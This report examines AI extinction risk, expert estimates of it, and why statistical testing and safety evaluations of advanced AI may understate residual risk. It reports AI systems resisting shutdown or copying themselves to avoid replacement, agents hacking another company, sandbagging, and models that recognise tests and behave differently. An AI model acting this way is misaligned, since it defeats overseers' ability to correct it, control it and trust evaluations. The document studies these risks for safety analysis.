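# Extinction risk that testing cannot remove, and the Extinction Principle in decisions about advanced AI

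## The decision and the argument in brief

Before releasing each new model, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design weapons, and add safeguards against what they find. Testing lowers some risks, but a number of prominent AI researchers believe it leaves a risk that every human being will die. Whether anyone may accept such a risk for the sake of AI's potential benefits is as much an ethical question as an engineering one.

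In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, approaches the decision through a taxi ride. A passenger is in the back of the car with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline, and simple arithmetic supports that choice. If the four people in the car have an average of forty years left to live, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 1.6 years of life, while the jump saves them twenty minutes in total. The expected loss is about 42,000 times the gain.

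Häggström compares the taxi ride to the choice that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release the language model GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a useful result against the chance of a far worse one, a system that takes control of the world from humans and possibly kills them all. Häggström names three differences. First, the passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Second, the stakes are far larger on both sides, because GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

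Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The lack of consent clearly does. The larger stakes do so only if the possible harm has grown by more than the possible benefit, and a model that helped to cure diseases would save lives as well as put them at risk. The unknown probability calls for restraint if ignorance should count against the person who imposes the risk. Häggström thinks it should, and he wants developers to show before release that the risk is small. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger successors, and it faced the same decision with each of them.

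### The terms and the steps

Existential risk is the broadest of these terms. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People may survive such an outcome. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. Extinction risk is a narrower term for the probability that an action or a technology ends the human species. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers have run all their tests and applied all their safeguards.

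This report uses two families of moral theory to judge the risk that testing cannot remove. Utilitarianism holds that people should maximise total wellbeing, which AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) describes as pleasure minus suffering, summed over all sentient beings. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome.

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

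1. Tests and safeguards leave some probability that an advanced AI system will end the human species.
2. That probability may be too high to accept, whatever benefits the system would bring.
3. If it is too high, the people who build and release such systems may have a duty to stop.

A critic can dispute any of these points. Good enough tests might make the probability of extinction negligible, although Häggström, who regards present testing as bankrupt, does not expect that. The benefits of advanced AI might include protection against other threats to human survival. And even if the probability is too high, a duty to stop follows only if we add a moral premise. The Extinction Principle is one such premise, and it forbids acts that risk human extinction, whatever their benefits.

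The principle's demands depend on its wording, above all on the word "risk". If "risk" means any probability above zero, the principle forbids even crossing a street, because doing so has a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. If it means only probabilities above a certain level, someone must choose and justify that level. Häggström judges it morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without "meaningful guarantees" that it will not one day kill everyone. Such guarantees need not be absolute, so his conclusion falls between the two readings.

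### Why AI might end the species, and why it might not

Häggström argues that humans, as products of imperfect evolution, are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence, so a machine could far exceed them in the abilities needed to take over the world, perhaps within years. Unless its developers align its goals with human welfare, it may act on quite different ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied this problem for two decades, describes how this could happen. Developers do not write a modern AI system line by line; they train it by rewarding behaviour they can observe. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, they have no method for giving the system a particular goal or verifying that it has one. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend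 to work against people who tried to switch it off or who needed the same resources, even if it did not hate them. MIRI adds that many of these problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers have to solve them at the first attempt. Other researchers worry that people would use powerful AI to make biological or chemical weapons. As a small piece of evidence for unwanted behaviour, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem.

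Skeptics stress that a break-in falls far short of extinction. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the talk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the bigger danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not dismiss the danger, but notes that people live across the globe in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would fail everywhere. Evidence of serious harm does not explain that. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, makes a similar point about the engineered virus that figures in many scenarios. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making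 one to building with Legos without instructions, where a single misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. This is a strong reason to doubt that present systems could make such a virus, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine more able than any virologist could, and that is the machine MIRI has in mind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is harder to answer because nobody can examine a machine that does not yet exist, though researchers can check some of the intermediate claims, such as whether today's systems resist shutdown.

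### Current estimates

In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) defines "p(doom)", a term used in the AI industry, as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He warns that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. LeCun is at the low end of the estimates Scribner collects. He calls every guess a wild one but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has put the probability at around 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at the high end, has said 99.99%.

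Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears in most such lists with 10% to 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him giving that as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes harm that people, organisations and states might do and is not an estimate of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that month that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton had given CNN 10% to 20% in August, and in April 2024,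 as MIRI records, he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

Surveys include researchers beyond those whom journalists call. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints the wording and results of one of its questions. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put a similar question to Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. The news site Cybernews polled AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, and Alliancy's French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*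 gives the results. Readers will also see figures from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome in the question | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers answered this question | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
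| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some held that too little is known for an estimate |
| Cybernews, October 2026, in Alliancy | 103 AI researchers | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 international experts | Catastrophic harm, for example over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, under business as usual |

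A single bad financial crash could satisfy the last row, so that row is not about extinction. The Cybernews figure does not define "catastrophe". Only the top two questions mention extinction, and both combine it with a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive, so the probability of extinction alone should be lower than the answers show. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a figure for extinction alone of near 3% for this century, from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament.

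In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The wording of the question also matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the risk within a hundred years, and Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher's view was "something like" 10%, double the median in the table. He may have meant another of the survey's questions, since several covered extinction with different framings. Grace and colleagues collected these answers in 2023, and AI has changed a good deal since then. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, but its results were not yet available at the time of writing.

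Who answers makes at least as much difference. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of the 2023 question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who fear extinction are more likely to attend such an event. A similar effect may influence the estimates of specialists, since the 60–80% in the Nordic survey came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, Häggström's own university. A high estimate also does not always go with a gloomy outlook. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the same Cybernews poll, states that 48.5% of the respondents expect AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. A researcher can consistently believe that and still give catastrophe one chance in ten.

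### What kind of number these are

These figures are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. They express how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. The 1% in the taxi case would be a measured frequency if a thousand drivers had jumped the bridge and ten had crashed, but nobody has a comparable record for machines that surpass human intelligence. In the CNN interview that Scribner cites, Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess".

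Häggström recalls an earlier case of this kind. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so in one sense the risk was always zero, but the people who had to decide did not know this and could act only on what they believed at the time.

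Some degrees of belief are still better founded than others. We can check forecasters on questions that resolve within a few years by counting how often events they gave a 10% chance happened. We cannot check extinction forecasts this way, because nobody would be alive to record that one had come true. We can only examine the reasons and assumptions behind them. MIRI's 90%, for instance, is conditional on there being no aggressive policy response. Someone who accepted that figure but saw an even chance that governments would respond and remove the danger entirely would put the overall probability at 45%.

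Also, most of the estimates above concern AI in general over a decade or a century, but a company decides about one model, as the taxi passenger decides about one jump. Spread evenly over fifty releases, a 10% chance of extinction comes to about 0.2% for each. But if almost all of the danger lies in the first system that clearly surpasses human abilities, releasing that system carries nearly the full 10%. Häggström advises treating every release as if it were that one, because no one knows in advance which it will be.

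## How low a probability testing can establish

A developer who wants to offer Häggström's "meaningful guarantees" could try to test a model until the remaining risk is demonstrably small. Whether that can work depends partly on elementary statistics. Engineers faced the same question decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors, and they did much of the best work on it.

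### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer gives a model n tasks, counting any attempt to escape human control as a failure, and the model completes them all without one. Let p be the probability of failure on a single task. If p is the same for every task and the results are independent, the probability of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n.

A high failure rate p makes a clean record of n trials unlikely. Statisticians commonly calculate the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and call it the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives −np ≈ −3 for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million trials in total.

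A widely used product with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail about a thousand times over a billion uses. Most of these attempts to escape control would presumably end harmlessly. If only one in a million of them led to extinction, the thousand failures would together carry an extinction risk of about 0.1%. Tests can bound the rate of failures, but nobody can measure by experiment what proportion of failures would lead to extinction, so that remains a matter of judgement.

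The 3/n rule also requires that the trials resemble real use. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition precise for robots and self-driving cars. It defines residual risk as the failure rate averaged over all the situations a system will meet, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs in operation. A simulator draws its situations from the engineers' estimate of those frequencies. If the estimate gives too little weight to the dangerous situations, a clean record in simulation understates the risk, however many trials it contains. Trials also fail to resemble real use if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

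### What the developer believed beforehand

The 95% means that people who rely on the method will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases, not that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound in this case. To get that kind of probability we need Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior (how likely each value of p seemed before the tests) and update it using the results.

One common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging over those weights gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m uses will all be clean. So after a million clean tests, the odds are about even that the next million uses will also be clean. The probability that the next billion will all be clean is 1,000,001 divided by 1,001,000,001, or about 0.1%, so a developer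 with this prior should be almost certain that at least one of them will fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for running time. If an observer starts from ignorance and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, they should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). To reach a 50% chance for the next billion hours, they would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

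A defender of testing can reply that the uniform prior is far too pessimistic. It gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million, and no chance that it is zero, yet some programs do not contain the fault in question. Suppose the developer assigns a 10% probability to the fault being absent and spreads the other 90% evenly over all failure rates. A system without the fault is certain to pass a million tests, while a system drawn from the uniform prior has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. A million clean tests therefore multiply the odds that the fault is absent by about a million, from 9 to 1 against to about 111,000 to 1 in favour. The chance of a billion uses without a failure rises to about 99.999%.

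Littlewood and Strigini, who set out the pessimistic result, offer support for this reply. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they returned to their argument after two decades and observed that the careful practices engineers use to avoid and remove bugs are evidence for the "probability of perfection". These practices give some reason to think that a program will never fail because of a bug, though they do not show that it fails only once in ten million hours.

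But the result depends as much on the 90% as on the 10%. The reply spreads the 90% over all failure rates, and nearly all of those are high enough that a million tests would have exposed them. If the developer instead fears a fault that occurs once in 100 million uses, a million tests would probably miss it, so the clean record is hardly evidence against it.

| Belief before testing | Chance of a clean billion uses after a million clean tests |
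|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | About 0.1% |
| 10% no fault; otherwise every rate equally likely | About 99.999% |
| 10% no fault; otherwise a fault that strikes once in 100 million uses | About 10% |
| 10% no fault; otherwise a fault that appears in use but never in tests | 10% |

The bottom two rows are plausible. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They explain that testing leaves such faults behind because faults that cause frequent errors appear early and programmers remove them. Similarly, when a developer trains an AI model out of every bad behaviour seen in tests, any bad behaviours that remain should tend to be rare. The model's clean test record is then partly a result of that selection, and it should not be treated as the record of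 a model drawn at random from all possible models.

So the two sides can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about the risk, because they differ on how likely a rare or hidden fault was before testing and whether the tests would have revealed it. For a short program with a clear specification, an engineer can inspect the code and defend a sizeable prior probability that it has no fault. Defending one for a large neural network is much harder if MIRI is right that developers have no way to verify what goal a system has acquired.

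### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Engineers needed answers to these questions because society had already set demanding targets, such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing such targets require. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years, but a single observed failure is still a poor basis for a statistical estimate.

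One shortcut engineers have tried is to remove each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over five repairs. Even if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They add that a repair may introduce a worse fault.

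Redundancy looks more promising if separately written programs fail independently, but experiments have counted against that assumption. In one design, three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

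Testers also cannot easily check whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the failure rate at three in ten billion per hour, more than 300 times too low. AI developers also assume independence whenever they multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, for instance when one AI model monitors another that had similar training.

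Indirect evidence gives limited assurance. If all n products made by a company's method have been ultra-reliable, and the observer began with no knowledge of the method, the chance that the next product will be ultra-reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the eleventh product falls short is still one in twelve. Mathematical proof can give more assurance, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they would not know it was ultra-reliable until it had been used a great deal. Learning through use is tolerable for a telephone exchange, but if a system might cause extinction, people could discover too late that it was not reliable enough.

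These results have exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. Butler and Finelli exempt slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the target that takes a flight computer a million years. Language models can also be tested faster, because a developer can run as many copies at once as its computers allow. Ten million copies would cut Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours of testing to six weeks.

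Littlewood and Strigini granted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt then is whether the test environment accurately represents real use and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure. They also rejected the hard numerical limits that other writers had read into their earlier paper, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it. Their work therefore does not rule out strong assurance about an AI system, but it puts the burden on whoever claims a very low probability to explain what justifies their confidence beyond the number of clean tests.

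### Certifying AI systems by statistics

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose bringing aviation's numerical approach to AI. They object that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without setting an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority first chooses the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then samples the system's behaviour in that range and must show that the failure rate is below the limit. The method does not require looking inside the model, so it applies to commercial systems whose makers keep the details secret.

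To take this measurement, the tester makes small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian, and records how much confidence the network gives to its leading wrong answer for each altered image. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can fit the curve and calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if the sample contains no mistakes. A second procedure averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample's average is likely to differ from the true average.

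Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They present it as a proof of concept, not as the certification of a real car, and point out that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take some 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. A simple count of trials without a failure would need only 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is notoriously conservative. Because a camera takes in many images every hour, the limit for each image would also have to be lower than one in a billion.

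Fitting a curve reduces the number of samples needed, but the small probability then depends on the curve's assumed shape in a region where the tester has seen few or no cases. On a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the fitted estimates came within 1% of an exact count. For language models, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution when random typing errors are added to the input, and the method then can give no formal guarantee. In one such trial its estimates were still off by no more than 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for measuring a failure rate of 5%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

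Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and that random sampling may miss a narrow region in which the system fails catastrophically. As one reason for wanting something better than ordinary benchmarks, they cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. This finding also suggests that it would be hard to define the agreed range for a system that accepts any text.

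The boundary is the main difficulty for extinction. A braking system has a known task, and engineers can list much of what might go wrong with it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a capable general-purpose system has effectively unlimited possible inputs and outputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them. He treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy, not a target, because AI lacks the accident records, well-defined types of failure and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. He and colleagues are more hopeful about robots and vehicles, for which they propose that engineers prove a modest limit on the failure rate and then lower it step by step. This approach suits machines whose failures are mostly survivable, since each crash supplies data for the next improvement.

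### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer overcomes all this and presents a careful argument that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that engineers can rarely be certain that a claim about safety is true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows for very small probabilities. The developer's figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the probability of catastrophe all things considered, including the chance that the argument contains a mistake. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

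P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, the stated risk might be one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk of catastrophe if there is one, and arrive at about one in a million.

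Calculating a smaller probability would not lower the total in the example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at a conference on global catastrophic risks. If we replace one in a billion with that number, the total stays at one in 100,000. The total falls only if a flaw becomes less likely or less dangerous.

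For an argument that an AI is safe, allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of error looks too low. Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract papers. A statistical study of the biomedical literature estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic that they are under pressure to get right. Hospital staff, for example, make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of administrations. Models and theories can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that left out radioactivity, which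 nobody had yet discovered. An argument about the behaviour of machines more capable than their makers has less settled theory behind it than either of these.

The 1% is harder to defend against objections that it is too high or too low. For a similar problem in engineering, Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming that the system fails whenever a key assumption proves false. That would put the total at 1 in 1,000. This is probably too severe here, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It is more natural to use the probability we would have assigned without the argument, since learning that the argument is flawed should return us roughly to that position. A person who would otherwise have given one release a 0.2% chance of causing extinction, as in the earlier example of fifty equally dangerous releases, gets a total of about two in a million. A person who would have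 said 10% gets one in 10,000. People who disagreed about the danger of AI would therefore still disagree after seeing a safety argument that they all consider very probably sound.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw might mean the true risk is lower than stated. They answer that a risk already stated as close to zero cannot be much lower. Another objection is that their reasoning seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism in view, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. An AI developer cannot use this reply if there is a plausible mechanism by which release could cause extinction and none of similar weight by which waiting could. Someone who expects AI to protect humanity from other dangers will say that waiting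 has such a mechanism too, because it delays that protection.

The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take stated risks at face value. In the example above, the 10% chance that they are right still puts the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. But the correction matters only for claims of very low risk. Someone who already puts the risk at 10% would hardly need to change that estimate.

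A developer can reduce the chance of error by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about one in 90 million. But as the experience with multiple software versions suggests, researchers with the same training and assumptions may make the same mistake. Ord and colleagues consider replication by other people the most effective remedy, along with a separate team assigned to argue that the danger is real. AI safety research shows little sign of such checks so far. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as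 high as 28%. But if most safety claims go unchecked by anyone outside the team that made them, those teams would have to justify putting the chance of error as low as 1 in 1,000.

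## Why tests of advanced AI show less than their numbers suggest

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tied a model's release to its test results. As Häggström describes it, testers rated the model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: breaking into computer systems, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting autonomously. The worst rating became the model's overall rating, which determined what OpenAI's own rules allowed. No released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but Häggström thinks this is mostly because none has been capable enough to seriously test such a scheme.

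The statistical bounds in the previous section apply to tests of advanced AI only if the tests resemble real use, do no harm themselves and can reveal the failure that matters. All three conditions are in doubt.

### Situations the tests leave out

No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, so surprises continue after release. Häggström points out that, since GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept discovering new abilities in advanced models for many months after their release. These gaps in testing would matter less if a model's behaviour in tests were a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

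Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many popular safety tests do not capture how safe an AI agent is. In these tests, the model reads a few sentences describing a situation, then judges an action or says what it would do. In one, the model imagines that it is a babysitter and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. A model can choose the right answer without having any stable tendency to act well.

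The greater danger comes from agents, in which software around a language model feeds it information and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a questionnaire version and an agent version of the same scene. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. In the agent version, it learns of the replacement from one email among others containing lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chatter. Nobody mentions copying, so the agent would have to notice the opportunity itself. It would also have many more actions to choose from and would see the results of each before taking the next. The questionnaire answer predicts the agent's behaviour only if the model can accurately predict what it would do and reports it truthfully.

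Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the answers carry over to how agents behave. If they don't, the natural remedy is to give agents realistic work and watch what they do, but that has its own problems.

### Systems that recognise a test

A model may recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it.

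*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate at which the model mentioned testing without being asked fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting these unprompted remarks, which fell by about four-fifths even though recognition when asked more than tripled. The question may itself have prompted some of the recognition, so Opus 4.6 may have recognised fewer than 45.5% of the tests while it was working.

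Later models have the same problem. In the system card reporting its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for signs that they recognise tests. They measured how each model's internal activity differed between prompts that announced a real user and those that announced an evaluator, then used that difference to score other prompts. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did. The score may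 partly reflect style, since benchmark questions read differently from chat messages. Two of the models made the distinction before their developers had trained them to act as assistants.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI in which researchers added reasoning about being tested to a model's written thoughts, or removed it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the model took covert actions. They also cite a 2026 experiment on open models, by Knecht and colleagues, in which a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would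 have been unreliable.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, and is equally likely to recognise each one, testers would measure a rate of about 0.55%, just over half the true rate. But scenarios that offer an easy escape from human control may look the most staged. If the model recognised 99.9% of those, testers would measure only a thousandth of the true rate in the scenarios that matter most.

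Häggström calls testing largely circular because testers can trust the results only if the model lacks the ability or the inclination to deceive them, which the tests are partly supposed to establish. He adds that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities the company had yet to develop tests for. He concludes that the testing procedure is, strictly speaking, useless.

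That goes too far, because the circularity undermines good results more than bad ones. If a model misbehaves in a test, the testers learn something whether or not it recognised the test. How much a pass shows depends on how likely a deceptive model was to pass too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. If an honest model would always pass and a deceptive one would fail half the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If a deceptive model would also always pass, the chance stays at 10%. If honest models fail 5% of the time through ordinary mistakes and deceptive ones never fail, a pass raises the chance to about 10.5%. A pass could then be evidence of deception, a possibility that Navaie raises.

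### Testing as exposure

Testers have to run a model to test it, so they are exposed to it before they have any results. Häggström gives the example of a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people. It could manipulate the testers, so someone would have to rule out this ability before starting the tests meant to measure it.

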